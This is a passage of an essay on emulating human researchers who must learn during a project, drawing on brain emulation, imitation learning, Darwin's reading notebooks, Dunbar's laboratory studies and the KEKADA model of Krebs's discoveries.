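# Emulating a researcher who would have to learn and change to solve a new problem

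## What does it mean to emulate a researcher who still has to learn?

An emulation of a person is a system built to think and act as that particular person does. The person it copies is called its original. The idea comes from computing, where one machine emulates another by reproducing its inner workings. Science fiction writers, philosophers and neuroscientists have applied it to minds. Some people in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, hope to emulate good human researchers, run many copies of them at high speed, and have them work on unsolved problems.

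A researcher who takes on an unsolved problem reads, tries things, fails, argues with colleagues and revises her opinions. By the time she has an answer, she knows and believes things that she did not at the start. Copying her perfectly as she is on the first day therefore does not settle how the copy should develop from there.

### Three routes to an emulation

One approach is to emulate the researcher's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, described a plan to scan a particular brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. They argued that this would require a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but not an understanding of the brain as a whole. The largest piece of human brain yet mapped down to single synapses, the connections between neurons,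 measures about one cubic millimetre, according to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times larger. The Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, estimates that human brain emulation is a few decades away.

In imitation learning, engineers record what people do and train a model to predict or reproduce it, which requires no scan. *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and other files, recording every keystroke they make in response, and training a model on the record until it has learned their habits of response. The designers would then freeze the model and run it. *Preparing for AI assisted alignment research* lists what to record from researchers: the version histories of documents and code, screen recordings,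 keystrokes, meetings, and a running spoken commentary. These records would keep some of the research process, most of which published papers leave out.

The third route is open to anyone with access to a large language model. Such a model has weights, the lasting parameters set by training, and a context, the text it is currently processing. A user can fill the context with a person's diaries, letters and articles and instruct the model to answer as that person. Alexey Turchin did this with his own material in *Sideloading* (2024), using about 300,000 tokens of facts about his life (a token is a few characters of text) and 800,000 tokens of memories, mostly from fifteen years of diaries. After a month's work he rated the result 70 per cent correct on facts and 20 per cent accurate on style and personality. The most important rating for research was for "brilliant insights", meaning valuable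 ideas that were not already in the material, and he put that near zero. These figures are rough, because he was judging a copy of himself and using the models of 2024.

Many neuroscientists would reserve the word "emulation" for the brain scan. Zanichelli and colleagues, for example, require an emulation to reproduce the internal causes of behaviour, and they call a system that only matches the outputs a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably invent one, while an emulation in their sense would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. This is a good distinction, and it gives a reason to expect more from some routes than from others. But the word is used broadly here, because all three routes are meant to stand in for a particular person and all three run into the same difficulty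 once that person has something to learn.

### Why anyone wants an emulated researcher

In *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers*, the alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth makes the case for emulation most briefly, arguing that the copies would do no worse than the real researchers would have done and might run faster. The first claim relies on the copies having familiar human motives. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a system trained to be indistinguishable from humans has a safe target, since no human has ever gained total control over humanity and very few would accept its extinction if they had. Speed matters because making very capable AI safe may take a huge amount of work in a short period, and *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that human researchers are slow and scarce. The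 boldest version is in *Project MIRI as a Service*, which describes thousands of copies of the staff of MIRI, a research institute in the field, running orders of magnitude faster than the real people.

Speed has since become the weaker reason to emulate a researcher. Ordinary AI systems that resemble nobody in particular now do alignment research, and in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) they cost about $4 an hour to run, against $150 an hour for the human researchers. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo from 2026, estimates that one brain emulation would take about 20,000 top-end AI chips and $40,000 an hour, and would run at no more than about five times human speed. An emulation can still offer a particular researcher's values, judgement and way of thinking a question through.

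A copy of a researcher starts with familiar motives, but these could change during a long project, before the copy does the work people want from it. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* favours emulation but warns that a copy made once would tend to drift from its original over time, in its beliefs, values or habits. In a related point about language models, johnswentworth argues that predicting what a researcher will have written by 2050 is a different task from letting a copy of that researcher work in a quiet place for decades, and that only in the second does anybody do the research.

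### A statistician and a problem outside her field

Suppose a laboratory asks a statistician how much data a certain kind of model needs before anyone can trust its predictions. Standard theory answers such questions when every setting of a model's parameters gives different predictions. In this model, whole families of settings give the same predictions, so the usual approximations fail. The tools that might replace them come from algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. She has never studied the subject and will need two years to learn enough of it.

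A simple model describes what happens to her. At any moment she is in some state *s*, which covers what she knows, believes, values and can do. Her habits of choice lead her from that state to an action *a*. The world returns an input *x*: a page of a textbook, a colleague's reply, the result of a calculation. Her learning rule *L* then takes her to the next state:

*s′* = *L*(*s*, *x*)

She starts in state *s*₀, with twenty years of experience in simulation, a distrust of abstract mathematics, and a belief that more data solves most problems. So she runs the standard approximation on larger and larger simulated data sets. The input *x*₀ is a curve showing that the error shrinks for a while and then stops. Another statistician might suspect the code and spend a month checking it. She instead stops believing that more data will help and begins to suspect the redundant settings, which puts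 her in state *s*₁.

In *s*₁ she writes to a geometer she knew as a student. The input this time is a textbook and a year of correspondence. By the end she can work out small cases by hand. She has also stopped thinking of abstraction as decoration, which is a change of taste as much as of knowledge, and it changes what she thinks is worth trying. In *s*₂ she looks for a general formula, which she would not have done a year before. Her attempts fail repeatedly. In the twentieth month she finds a counterexample to the whole approach, which brings her to her end state, *s*₃. She concludes that the laboratory's question has no single answer until the laboratory says which settings it considers plausible in advance, a conclusion she would have called an evasion on the first day.

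Her state governs what she makes of each input, through *L*. It also governs which inputs she meets, because she chose the simulation and whom to write to. An emulation with a slightly different state may therefore choose different things to read and also interpret the same material differently. The model also allows for a person who gets better at learning. *L* stays fixed, but it takes her state as an argument, so she learns more from the same proof in *s*₂ than she would have in *s*₀.

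Sandberg and Bostrom define a simulation in almost these terms, as a system whose state evolves under some dynamics, driven by inputs and producing outputs. Under their strict definition, a simulation is an emulation when its internal dynamics are identical to those of the original. An emulation of the statistician would therefore need her learning rule as well as her memories.

### Matching her now, along the way and at the end

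Snapshot fidelity is how closely the emulation matches the researcher at the moment of copying. An examiner could test it on the first day by asking both the same questions about statistics, colleagues, politics and how she would start on the laboratory's problem.

Trajectory fidelity is how closely the emulation's development matches one that the researcher could have gone through. More than one development can qualify, since the geometer might have been on leave and the researcher might have found another teacher and a different approach. Sandberg and Bostrom allow for noise and chaos in the brain in the same way. Two emulations may behave differently from each other and from the original, as long as each stays within the range expected of the original under the same disturbances. The essay *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains*, in Asterisk, sets a similar standard for a worm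 with only about 300 neurons. A good simulation should keep acting like a real worm over time instead of accumulating error.

Finally, the emulation should reach the same conclusions as the researcher or, by a stricter standard, end up as the same sort of person.

A copy that does not learn, for which *L*(*s*, *x*) is just *s*, can pass a test on the first day and still fail later. At first it answers the examiner's questions perfectly and proposes the same simulations that the researcher would, but six months later it proposes those simulations again. Most brain simulations to date are of this kind, because their builders leave out the changes in synapses by which brains learn. The 2026 memo estimates that such a copy might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes.

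Something close to this has happened with a prompted model. *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* (2026) describes a language-model copy of a Russian scientist who died in 2022, three months after the preliminary defence of his thesis on statistical methods for time series. The copy ran on a fixed file of his writings and records. When a friend told it that one of his articles had come out months before, it acknowledged this, but in later conversations it again said that it ought to finish the article. Its builder added a store of knowledge that updates after every conversation and takes priority over the old file. That fixed the outdated facts, but the copy still often repeats itself when discussing the thesis. Friends found its style and interests highly accurate, but it did not finish the thesis.

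A copy that does learn can fail in a way that is harder to detect. Suppose the statistician begins her work in geometry 90 per cent confident that it will lead somewhere, each failed attempt multiplies her confidence by 0.95, and she would abandon the approach if her confidence fell below 20 per cent. Her emulation is identical except that each failure multiplies its confidence by 0.90. After one failure, she is about 86 per cent confident and the emulation is 81 per cent confident, a gap that no interview would reveal. The emulation gives up at the fifteenth failure, whereas she would have continued until the thirtieth. If the counterexample that taught her so much comes after the twentieth failure, the emulation never sees it, goes back to simulations and reports that the problem is intractable.

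These numbers are invented, but the memo gives a biological reason to worry about such errors. Drugs, sleep loss and small genetic differences all alter how people learn and regulate emotion, while many patients who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. This suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would stay coherent and recognisable but diverge from its original, much as a person might on long-term medication. No human emulation exists to test this on, and existing success criteria would not reliably catch the fault either. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, the species-level entry includes learning capacity, and the individual-level entry includes memories, skills and correct responses. Neither entry covers how one person learns differently from another.

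An AI system could also match her results without matching how she reached them. If it already knew algebraic geometry, it might find the counterexample in an afternoon and write it up in her style. This would be better than an emulation for a laboratory that wanted only the mathematics, since anyone competent can check a counterexample. But she also concluded that the question needed restating, which is a judgement, and a laboratory that trusts it does so partly because of how she came to it.

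Her two years can be written as one learning rule applied three times: *s*₃ = *L*(*L*(*L*(*s*₀, *x*₀), *x*₁), *x*₂). A copying technique aims to reproduce *s*₀, and it is disputed whether imitation can also supply what is needed to get from there to *s*₃. Whether the person in *s*₃ is still the one who began is a question for both philosophers and engineers. Before addressing either issue, we need to ask how the development of an emulated researcher should be modelled and how much her starting state constrains her final one.

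## How much do researchers change while working on a problem?

The statistician in the previous section is invented, but real researchers change too, and a few records make it possible to measure how much. Charles Darwin listed the books he read while he worked out his theory of evolution. A psychologist sat in on the weekly meetings of biology laboratories and recorded them. More recently, several groups have studied what happens to scientists who move to a new subject.

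A researcher can change in three ways while working on a problem, and some would be harder to emulate than others. She learns new facts, such as the point at which the statistician's error stopped shrinking. She gains new concepts and skills, which let her ask questions that would have meant nothing to her before. She may also acquire new aims or standards, so that she wants a different sort of answer or accepts one she would once have refused. A builder can supply facts by adding them to a file. The copy of Igor Kiriluk learned that his article had come out this way, but it kept repeating itself about his thesis. New concepts and standards are harder to supply because they change how a person interprets everything she reads afterwards.

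### Darwin's reading, 1837 to 1860

Darwin's lists of the books he had read run from 1837, soon after he returned from his voyage on the *Beagle*, to 1860, the year after he published *The Origin of Species*. He also listed books he meant to read, with reminders such as "Read Aristotle to see whether any of my views are ancient" (*Darwin's reading notebooks*, Darwin Correspondence Project). In *Exploration and Exploitation of Victorian Science in Darwin's Reading Notebooks*, Murdock, Allen and DeDeo (2017) found the full text of 665 of the 687 English non-fiction titles and measured how much each one differed from what he had read before.

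They began with a topic model, a statistical method that groups words which tend to occur together into topics and then describes each book as a mixture of them. One book might be mostly geology with some travel, another mostly botany. They used 80 topics. To compare two mixtures they used Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how surprised someone who expects the mixture *p* will be on meeting the mixture *q*:

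*D*(*q*|*p*) = Σ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

The sum runs over the topics, and the result is in bits. Murdock and colleagues explain the divergence with a guessing game. Suppose a parent thinks of the word A half the time, and of B and C a quarter of the time each. A child who asks "is it A?" and then "is it B?" needs 1.5 questions on average. A second parent thinks of B half the time, and of A and C a quarter of the time each. If the child asks this parent the same questions in the same order, she needs 1.75 on average, because her questions suit the first parent's habits. The extra quarter of a question is the divergence, 0.25 bits.

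For each book they calculated the surprise twice, once against the book Darwin had just finished and once against the average of everything he had read so far. The two measures can differ, since the fifth book on an unfamiliar subject is close to the fourth but still far from most of what the reader has read. For a baseline they shuffled his list 1,000 times, never placing a book before its date of publication.

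Over the whole period, Darwin moved between more similar books than he would have by chance. The average step from one book to the next was 10.78 bits, against 11.41 for the shuffled lists. Always choosing the most similar unread book would have cut the step to 2.11 bits. But his habits changed over the period, as splitting it by his main projects shows. The figures below are in bits per book, above or below the shuffled lists.

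| Period | Main project | Surprise against the last book | Surprise against all earlier books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1837 to September 1846 | Writing up the *Beagle* voyage | −0.68 | −0.09 |
| October 1846 to September 1854 | Barnacles | −0.96 | −0.06 |
| September 1854 to 1860 | The species theory | +0.32 | +0.26 |

During the barnacle years, Darwin chose books even closer in subject to the ones he had just read. After 9 September 1854, when he began sorting his notes on species, his reading jumped between subjects more than a random ordering of the same books would have. Most mathematical theories of search recommend the opposite order, exploring widely first and specialising later. Murdock and colleagues suggest that Darwin may have done his exploring before 1837, or that he may have needed the years of focused work to gain the ability and confidence to range widely. If the second explanation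 is right, the way Darwin learned had changed by 1854, and a copy made in 1837 would have had to change in the same way.

They also searched for the turning points without his biography, using a statistical model to find breaks in the surprise figures alone. The model placed one break on 27 May 1846, a few months before he began work on barnacles, and the other on 16 September 1854, a week after his journal entry. The second match is weaker than it looks, because the book-to-book figures fitted slightly better with no break once they penalised the model for its extra parameters. But a break appears at almost the same point in the figures comparing each book with all earlier ones, and the 1854 break remained when they changed the number of topics.

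Darwin read these books in an order more surprising than their publication order, so he was not simply following the science of his day as it appeared.

The notebooks are evidence that Darwin's reading and projects changed. To see whether the reading affected his theory, *Quantitative and Qualitative Approaches to the Development of Darwin's Origin of Species* (Murdock, Allen and DeDeo, 2018) compared it with what he wrote. Darwin had set out his theory in private essays in 1842 and 1844 and left his wife instructions for publication in case he died, but he waited until 1859 to publish. Historians have attributed the delay to fear of persecution, illness, and a popular 1844 book that exposed gaps in his argument. Others think he needed more time to collect evidence.

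At any given date, the *Origin* is further from what Darwin had read by then than either essay is. But each text is closer to his reading at the time he wrote it than the previous text was to his reading when he wrote that one. The *Origin*'s topics were less familiar to him in 1844 than the essays' topics were, and his later reading partly closed the gap. In 1853, for example, he read Falconer's report on the teak forests of the Tenasserim provinces, and the *Origin* mentions Falconer six times. Murdock and colleagues conclude that his reading after 1844 mattered to what he eventually wrote, though they add that such models need close reading of the texts to back them up. The caution is fair, because a reading list that keeps growing more varied will tend to come closer to any wide-ranging book. Still, an emulation of Darwin as he was in 1844 would have had the central idea and very little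 of the later evidence. It could have reproduced the essay, but it would have had to learn more before it could write the *Origin*.

### What scientists do with results they did not expect

A reading list shows what a researcher read, but very little about what they did with it. To study scientists' reasoning as it happened, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university, which he describes in *How scientists think* (1997). He spent the first four months getting to know the people, and found that many new ideas came up in the weekly laboratory meeting. From then on he interviewed a scientist about hypotheses and plans before the meeting, recorded the meeting, and interviewed the scientist again afterwards. By the end of the year he had data on 19 projects.

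Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analysed twelve meetings that Dunbar attended in three laboratories. Of the 417 results the scientists presented, 223 (53 per cent) went against their predictions. The scientists first blamed the method, for instance a wrong incubation temperature, for 196 of these and offered a theoretical explanation for only 27 (12 per cent). They then followed up 154 of the unexpected results, and 84 came out the same way again. For these 84, they gave 51 theoretical explanations (61 per cent) and 33 methodological ones. In interviews, the scientists justified their caution by how often experiments go wrong for uninteresting reasons.

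An earlier analysis suggests that researchers more readily believe surprising results. Baker (1994), in *How Scientists Reason*, studied four meetings of one immunology laboratory under Dunbar's supervision and found that unexpected results prompted more reasoning and more new hypotheses than expected ones. Dunbar's own chapter reports 176 exchanges about unexpected results in four meetings, against 23 about expected ones, and little effort to explain the unexpected results away. This is hard to reconcile with the later count of 196 out of 223, which deserves more weight because the earlier count covers only 18 unexpected results from a single laboratory. In both counts, scientists pursued most of their unexpected results.

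Fugelsang and colleagues then tested how a person's existing beliefs affect what she learns from new data. They asked 32 participants to judge, from a series of patients, whether a red pill caused happiness. Participants first read either that the pill raised serotonin, a plausible cause, or that it attacked a bacterium with no known link to mood. On a five-point scale, their ratings were 2.03 points higher after strong data than after weak data when the theory was plausible, but only 1.27 points higher when it was implausible. In the previous section's model, the same input *x* moved people by different amounts because they were in different states *s*. Once they had seen 40 patients, the theory no longer reliably affected how much the data counted.

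Researchers who accept a repeated result may learn only a new fact, but Dunbar also recorded a meeting at which people's concepts changed. He altered the names of the diseases to protect the laboratory, but kept the steps of the reasoning. A young researcher had expected the immune cells behind one disease to gather in the heart and those behind another to gather in the joints, but he found both types in both places. The head of the laboratory asked what the two types had in common that would let them into the heart. The researcher thought of a colleague's experiments and inferred that both types carried the same chemical modification. Others built on this until they saw that they had been treating two mechanisms as one. One gets the cells into an organ, and the other starts the disease there. Everyone in the room shouted when they realised that the new account applied to a whole class of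 autoimmune diseases.

The researcher went into one meeting with a puzzling fact and, with other people's help, came out with a different idea of how the diseases work. At another meeting, in a laboratory that studied HIV, a speaker drew eleven general conclusions from his data, and his colleagues narrowed, widened, replaced or rejected seven of them. An emulation of either man, working alone, would lack the input from others that changed his mind.

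### The cost of moving to a distant subject

Dunbar's recordings also suggest where scientists get their ideas. He counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings, and all but two compared one piece of biology with another. When the scientists drew an analogy to the organism they were already studying, they usually had a particular experiment in mind, most often one from their own laboratory. A researcher who moves to a distant subject can no longer rely on most of this knowledge for analogies.

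Ryan Hill and colleagues estimated the cost of such moves in *The pivot penalty in research*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025 and covers millions of papers and patents. They took the journals that a new paper cites and compared them with the journals its author had cited before. If *r* lists how many references the new paper makes to each journal, and *h* lists the same for the author's earlier work, the size of the pivot is

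1 − (*r* · *h*) / (|*r*| |*h*|)

The score is 0 when the new paper cites the same journals as the author's earlier papers, in the same proportions, and 1 when it cites none of those journals. Suppose the statistician has only ever cited one journal. If half the references in her next paper are to that journal and half are to a geometry journal, she scores 0.29. If they are all to the geometry journal, she scores 1.

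Hill and colleagues also found that 7.4 per cent of papers with the smallest pivots were among the 5 per cent most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2 per cent of papers with the largest pivots. The penalty also appeared when outside events such as the COVID-19 pandemic prompted the move, which suggests that the pattern is not only due to people moving when their old work stops producing results.

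The numbers have other possible explanations. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version praised the data and the breadth of the method, but thought the timing of rewards might explain part of the result and questioned the use of journals rather than fields to define a subject. Citations also depend on reputation and contacts, which a newcomer lacks however much she has learned.

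*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) studies applicants to doctoral programmes, who have little reputation to lose. Even they face a penalty for crossing into another discipline. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of it, which suggests that much of the penalty comes from how evaluators see outsiders. But applicants who cross over and enrol are also less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. These outcomes are better evidence that they arrive without something they need.

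A researcher's starting knowledge probably helps less the further a problem lies from it. A faithful emulation of the statistician would have the same disadvantage in algebraic geometry as she did. Her twenty years of experience would help it choose a simulation, but it would need to learn new concepts and skills for the geometry, as she did.

### The parts of the path that nobody wrote down

Even Darwin's records have large gaps. The Darwin Correspondence Project warns that the notebooks are far from a complete list of what he read. Darwin marked quite a few titles as read in a library catalogue without entering them in the notebooks, and his son Francis remembered books his father had labelled "only skimmed". Murdock and colleagues left out Darwin's reading in fiction and foreign languages, and did not use the more than 15,000 letters he wrote or received before 1869.

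Researchers' memories do not fill such gaps. Dunbar asked the researcher with the misplaced immune cells how he had made his discovery one week, one month, three months and nine months after the meeting. He never recalled the analogies, or that the group had worked the idea out together. Dunbar found that laboratory notebooks also miss many of the key steps, and that meetings gave a much more accurate picture than notebooks, interviews or published papers. Citation studies cover only the finished papers. *Why/How to Study Scientific Thinking* argues that historical records give less access to scientists' thinking than observing them at work. Historians occasionally have better records, such as the laboratory notebooks of the biochemist Hans Krebs, which were detailed enough for others to build a program that modelled his discovery.

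Changes in a researcher's aims and standards leave the least evidence. Darwin began studying barnacles in 1846 because he noticed a gap in the literature while finishing his *Beagle* notes, and he worked on them for eight years. We can tell from his notebooks that his project changed, but not whether he had come to want something different from science or to hold arguments to a higher standard.

Each of these people also lived only once. Nobody can return Darwin to 1837, withhold Malthus's essay on population for a year, and see what he writes. The closest thing to a second attempt is the work of Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently and sent Darwin his essay in 1858. By the measure Murdock and colleagues used, Wallace's essay is more similar to Darwin's essays of 1842 and 1844 than to the *Origin*, and Darwin thought nobody could have written a better short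 abstract of his 1842 sketch. But Wallace had a different starting state and different books, so his essay can't settle where a second Darwin would have ended up. That would take repeated runs from the same starting state, which are impossible with a person.

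## What must be copied for an emulation to learn as the person would?

A programmer can write a program that starts with what a researcher knew and see whether it learns what the researcher learned. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and his doctoral student Deepak Kulkarni did this in the 1980s with KEKADA, a program that models how the biochemist Hans Krebs discovered the way the body makes urea. KEKADA is much too crude to count as an emulation of Krebs, but it is useful here because Kulkarni and Simon had to write down everything the program needed in order to learn.

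The statistician's two years of work on the laboratory's question depended on four things: her starting knowledge, the learning rule that turned results into new beliefs, the habits that determined what she read or tried next, and the textbooks, colleagues and calculations she got answers from. An emulation that lacks any one of these will go wrong, even if its builders copy the other three perfectly.

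### How KEKADA follows Krebs

In 1932 Krebs and his assistant Kurt Henseleit worked out how mammals make urea, the substance that carries waste nitrogen out of the body. They put slices of liver in a solution, added various substances and measured what came out. When they added a little ornithine, an amino acid, to ammonia, the tissue made a surprisingly large amount of urea. Three reactions explain this:

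ammonia + carbon dioxide + ornithine → citrulline + water

citrulline + ammonia → arginine + water

arginine + water → ornithine + urea

The cycle uses up ornithine at the start and returns it at the end, so the same ornithine can be reused many times. If we add the reactions together and cancel whatever appears on both sides, two molecules of ammonia and one of carbon dioxide become one of urea and one of water.

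Kulkarni and Simon relied on the historian Frederic Holmes's account instead of studying Krebs directly. Holmes had combined Krebs's publications, his laboratory notebooks and interviews with him made years after the discovery. The notebooks recorded the experiments and their results, and the interviews added Krebs's own memories of the work. From this account they extracted heuristics, or rules of thumb for choosing what to do next, and wrote them into the program as conditions and actions.

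*Experimentation in Machine Discovery* (Kulkarni and Simon, 1990) describes the loop in which the program, KEKADA, works. KEKADA begins with a surprising result and proposes hypotheses to explain it. It picks one, proposes experiments to test it, and predicts a range of results for each experiment. It might predict that liver slices with ornithine and ammonia will make urea at a rate between 2 and 10 units. The user then types in the actual result. If the rate is 7, KEKADA updates its confidence in the hypothesis, which it stores as five counts: successes, failures, effort spent without success, and inconclusive signs for and against. If the rate is 20, the result counts as a surprise, and KEKADA abandons its current plan and restarts the loop with the new result as its subject.

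Most of the hypotheses come from a few general strategies.

| Strategy | Hypothesis about the surprising effect | Experiments proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Magnify it | A change in the apparatus will make it stronger | Change one part of the apparatus at a time |
| Find its scope | Other substances of the same class show it too | Try other members of the class, taking account of cost and availability |
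| Find the relevant factors | Some of the ingredients are unnecessary | Leave out one ingredient at a time |
| Divide and conquer | One step in a known sequence is behaving oddly | Test that step alone |
| Relate it to another oddity | Both belong to one chain, A → B → C | Compare how fast C forms from A and from B |

Kulkarni and Simon show their program KEKADA working on the problem Krebs took up in 1933, the year after the urea discovery. It starts with the surprising fact that ornithine produces ammonia in kidney tissue, some background chemistry, and three reactions that chemists had already proposed for how amino acids lose their nitrogen. It tries to magnify the ammonia production, which fails, and then tests how widely the effect occurs. Once four different amino acids have produced ammonia in the kidney, it generalizes the result to all amino acids, which lets it connect the effect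 to the three proposed reactions. It tests the one that uses oxygen, choosing alanine because it is cheap and reactive, and the results fit that reaction.

KEKADA then collects data on more amino acids, and glutamic acid yields less of the expected acid product than the others did. The program treats this as a new surprise and proposes that a side reaction is consuming the product and that arsenite, a poison, might block that reaction. It predicts that arsenite will leave the amount of ammonia unchanged, but both the acid product and the ammonia increase. One possible explanation for this second surprise is that ammonia is reacting with something. KEKADA rules out an explanation based on a wider class of acids, combines glutamic acid with ammonia, and gets glutamine. Krebs had reached the same result, and nobody before him had known that glutamine played any role in metabolism.

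Kulkarni and Simon judge that KEKADA's behaviour matches that of scientists very well and that the program is a good model of the heuristics Krebs used. The agreement with Krebs is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they drew the heuristics from the record of his work and then compared the program with the same record. KEKADA's success on other problems is stronger evidence. It rediscovered the structure of ordinary alcohol, which the chemist Williamson had established in 1853, and the fact that a changing current in one coil of wire produces a current in another. But scientists also used heuristics the program lacked, and Kulkarni and Simon concluded that KEKADA, as it stood, would not make a good experimental scientist.

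Kulkarni and Simon also asked how much of the method was specific to Krebs. Of KEKADA's 43 heuristics, 28 apply in any field and 15 belong to a particular field, such as biochemistry. None applies only to a single problem such as urea, and the program used 31 of them on more than one task. They therefore treated the general heuristics and the control loop as a model of scientific experimentation in general. This is useful for building an automated scientist but makes it harder to emulate Krebs in particular. If most of the heuristics are common to good experimenters, whatever made Krebs work as he did must lie largely in his knowledge and in how he ranked the heuristics. KEKADA does rank its heuristics, but Kulkarni and Simon present the ranking as part of a general method.

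### Whether the program models Krebs

Simon accepted that a program can reach the same discovery as a scientist by a different route. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) argued that such simulations contain processes sufficient to make a discovery, and so provide a possible explanation of how the scientist did it. Similarly, the philosopher Lindley Darden (1997) wrote in *Recent Work in Computational Scientific Discovery* that most simulations explain how a discovery could have happened. She also warned that if the builder represents the problem too helpfully, the program trivially reproduces the answer, and if not helpfully enough, it makes no progress. KEKADA faces the same risk, since Kulkarni and Simon decided which pieces of 1930s chemistry to include.

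The philosopher Stephen Downes doubted that the notebooks could show what went on in Krebs's head. His *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery* points out that scientists fill in a notebook at the end of a task or a day, and mostly record results and procedures. The physicist Robert Millikan's notebooks contain columns of figures and remarks such as "beautiful, publish this". Published papers are worse evidence, because their purpose is to give good reasons for a result, whatever led the scientist to it. Interviews may also be unreliable, since Dunbar's young immunologist could not recall the analogies behind his own discovery. Kulkarni and Simon might answer that they needed only the sequence of experiments, which notebooks record well, but different habits of thought can produce the same sequence.

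Downes's other objection matters more for emulation. For much of the time Henseleit did all the experimental work and kept the laboratory notes, while Krebs worked on theory and other projects. KEKADA models a single mind, so in Downes's view it does not model the actual discovery. He allowed that a programmer could write a version with two problem solvers that combine their results. An emulation of Krebs alone would have the same problem, because it would need someone to do Henseleit's work, and a different assistant might notice different things.

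Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May took up the urea discovery after reading a publication of Simon's, analysed it from the laboratory notebooks, and proposed a rival model. Their group gathered notebooks, letters and publications for several historical discoveries, worked out methodological rules to account for each step, and programmed those rules as a model of discovery. A version called the Urea Modeler simulates the work of both Krebs and Henseleit, whose complete notebooks survive. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science uses it to study how the two men designed experiments, arrived at hypotheses, and found and corrected mistakes.

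KEKADA as published handles experimental errors poorly. When a result falls outside the predicted range, the program goes straight to its strategies for explaining it, without checking for a fault such as the wrong temperature or repeating the run to see whether the result holds. The biologists whom Dunbar recorded usually blamed the method first. An emulation that followed KEKADA's loop would try to explain many results that Krebs would probably have recognised as errors.

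The two sides met at a symposium on methods of discovery that Valdes-Perez chaired at Stanford in March 1995. Graßhoff and May compared their explanation with KEKADA's and judged KEKADA harshly. Simon replied that theirs was an interesting model and defended his and Kulkarni's approach. He also distinguished theories that explain what scientists actually do from theories that demonstrate efficient ways to make discoveries. His own symposium paper, *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?* (Simon, 1995), covered both. In it he described how good scientists react to surprise, first determining the scope of the phenomenon and then looking for its mechanism, and he recommended the same procedure to aspiring scientists. His examples were Krebs and ornithine, and Fleming and penicillin.

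The two models agree more than the dispute suggests. Graßhoff and May also found that methods specific to a field varied, but they unexpectedly found a common stock of general rules for building models and testing causal hypotheses across cases. They did set a higher standard of evidence. In *The discovery of the urea cycle*, Graßhoff (1998) proposed that to show an event mattered to a discovery, the historian must show that the work would have gone differently without it, with everything else the same. Historians cannot rerun the past to check this, but researchers can rerun a program with one thing changed, and Darden counts such "what-if" experiments among the benefits of building one. The same test can be applied to the four ingredients by removing each in turn.

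### What goes wrong when one ingredient is missing

According to Simon, there is "no surprise without expectations, and no expectations without knowledge." If KEKADA had its heuristics and a laboratory but no knowledge of chemistry, it could not predict that glutamic acid would behave like other amino acids, so the low yield would not count as a surprise.

He gave an example from his own life. As a student in 1935, he studied how Milwaukee divided money between maintaining its playgrounds and paying people to lead activities on them. His economics courses had taught him that the sensible division is the one at which the next dollar brings the same return in either use. He found nobody who thought this way. The officials in charge of activities and of maintenance each wanted more money for their own area. This puzzled him, and he went on to develop the idea of bounded rationality, that people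 who cannot find the best option look for one that is good enough. He wrote that without the economics, the officials' behaviour would have seemed entirely natural.

An emulation can also go wrong by starting with too much knowledge. An emulation of the young Simon that had read his later books would recognise the officials' behaviour at once and have nothing to investigate. If its builder wants to know what the young Simon would have made of the problem, later knowledge is as much an error in the starting state as missing knowledge.

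Without a learning rule, KEKADA would test four amino acids, find ammonia each time, and propose testing them again, much as the copy of Igor Kiriluk kept repeating itself. A slightly wrong rule would cause errors later, as it did in the emulated statistician that gave up too early. KEKADA draws a general conclusion about a class when more than three of its members show an effect. An emulation of Krebs that needed twelve members to generalize would still be testing amino acids when he had moved on to glutamic acid.

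During a run, KEKADA gains facts and general statements about chemistry, but its 43 heuristics do not change. It cannot acquire a concept it was not given the means to express, or start looking for a different kind of answer, as the statistician did. A fuller model would have to let experience change its heuristics too.

An emulation could draw the right lesson from every result and still learn little if it had no habits for choosing experiments. Liver and kidney slices can be combined with a vast number of substances at many concentrations. KEKADA searches a small part of these combinations by attending to surprises, trying classes of substance before single exotic ones, and choosing a cheap reagent where any would do. If it chose experiments at random, it might never add arsenite to glutamic acid. An emulation with somebody else's habits would have a milder version of this problem.

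The world is the easiest ingredient for a builder to forget, because it is not part of the person. KEKADA cannot run experiments, so when it proposes one, a person supplies the result. If the program had to fill in results from its own predictions, every result would fall inside the predicted range. The program would never encounter a surprise, and its tallies of success would rise with each imaginary experiment, so it would end with the same beliefs and more confidence in them. Similarly, Simon wrote that if he had not gone to see how the city made its budget, he could have gone on believing that economic theory described it.

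An emulation in a sealed computer can still get real answers to questions that need only calculation or proof. Much of the statistician's work was on such questions. But if the builders replace her colleague the geometer with a character the emulation imagines, the emulation can only get replies that it could have thought of itself.

### Theorists and experimenters

KEKADA suggests that scientists share most of their heuristics. *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes* (Dunbar and Klahr, 1988) shows how differently people can use them. It reports three studies in which people had to discover how one key on a toy works.

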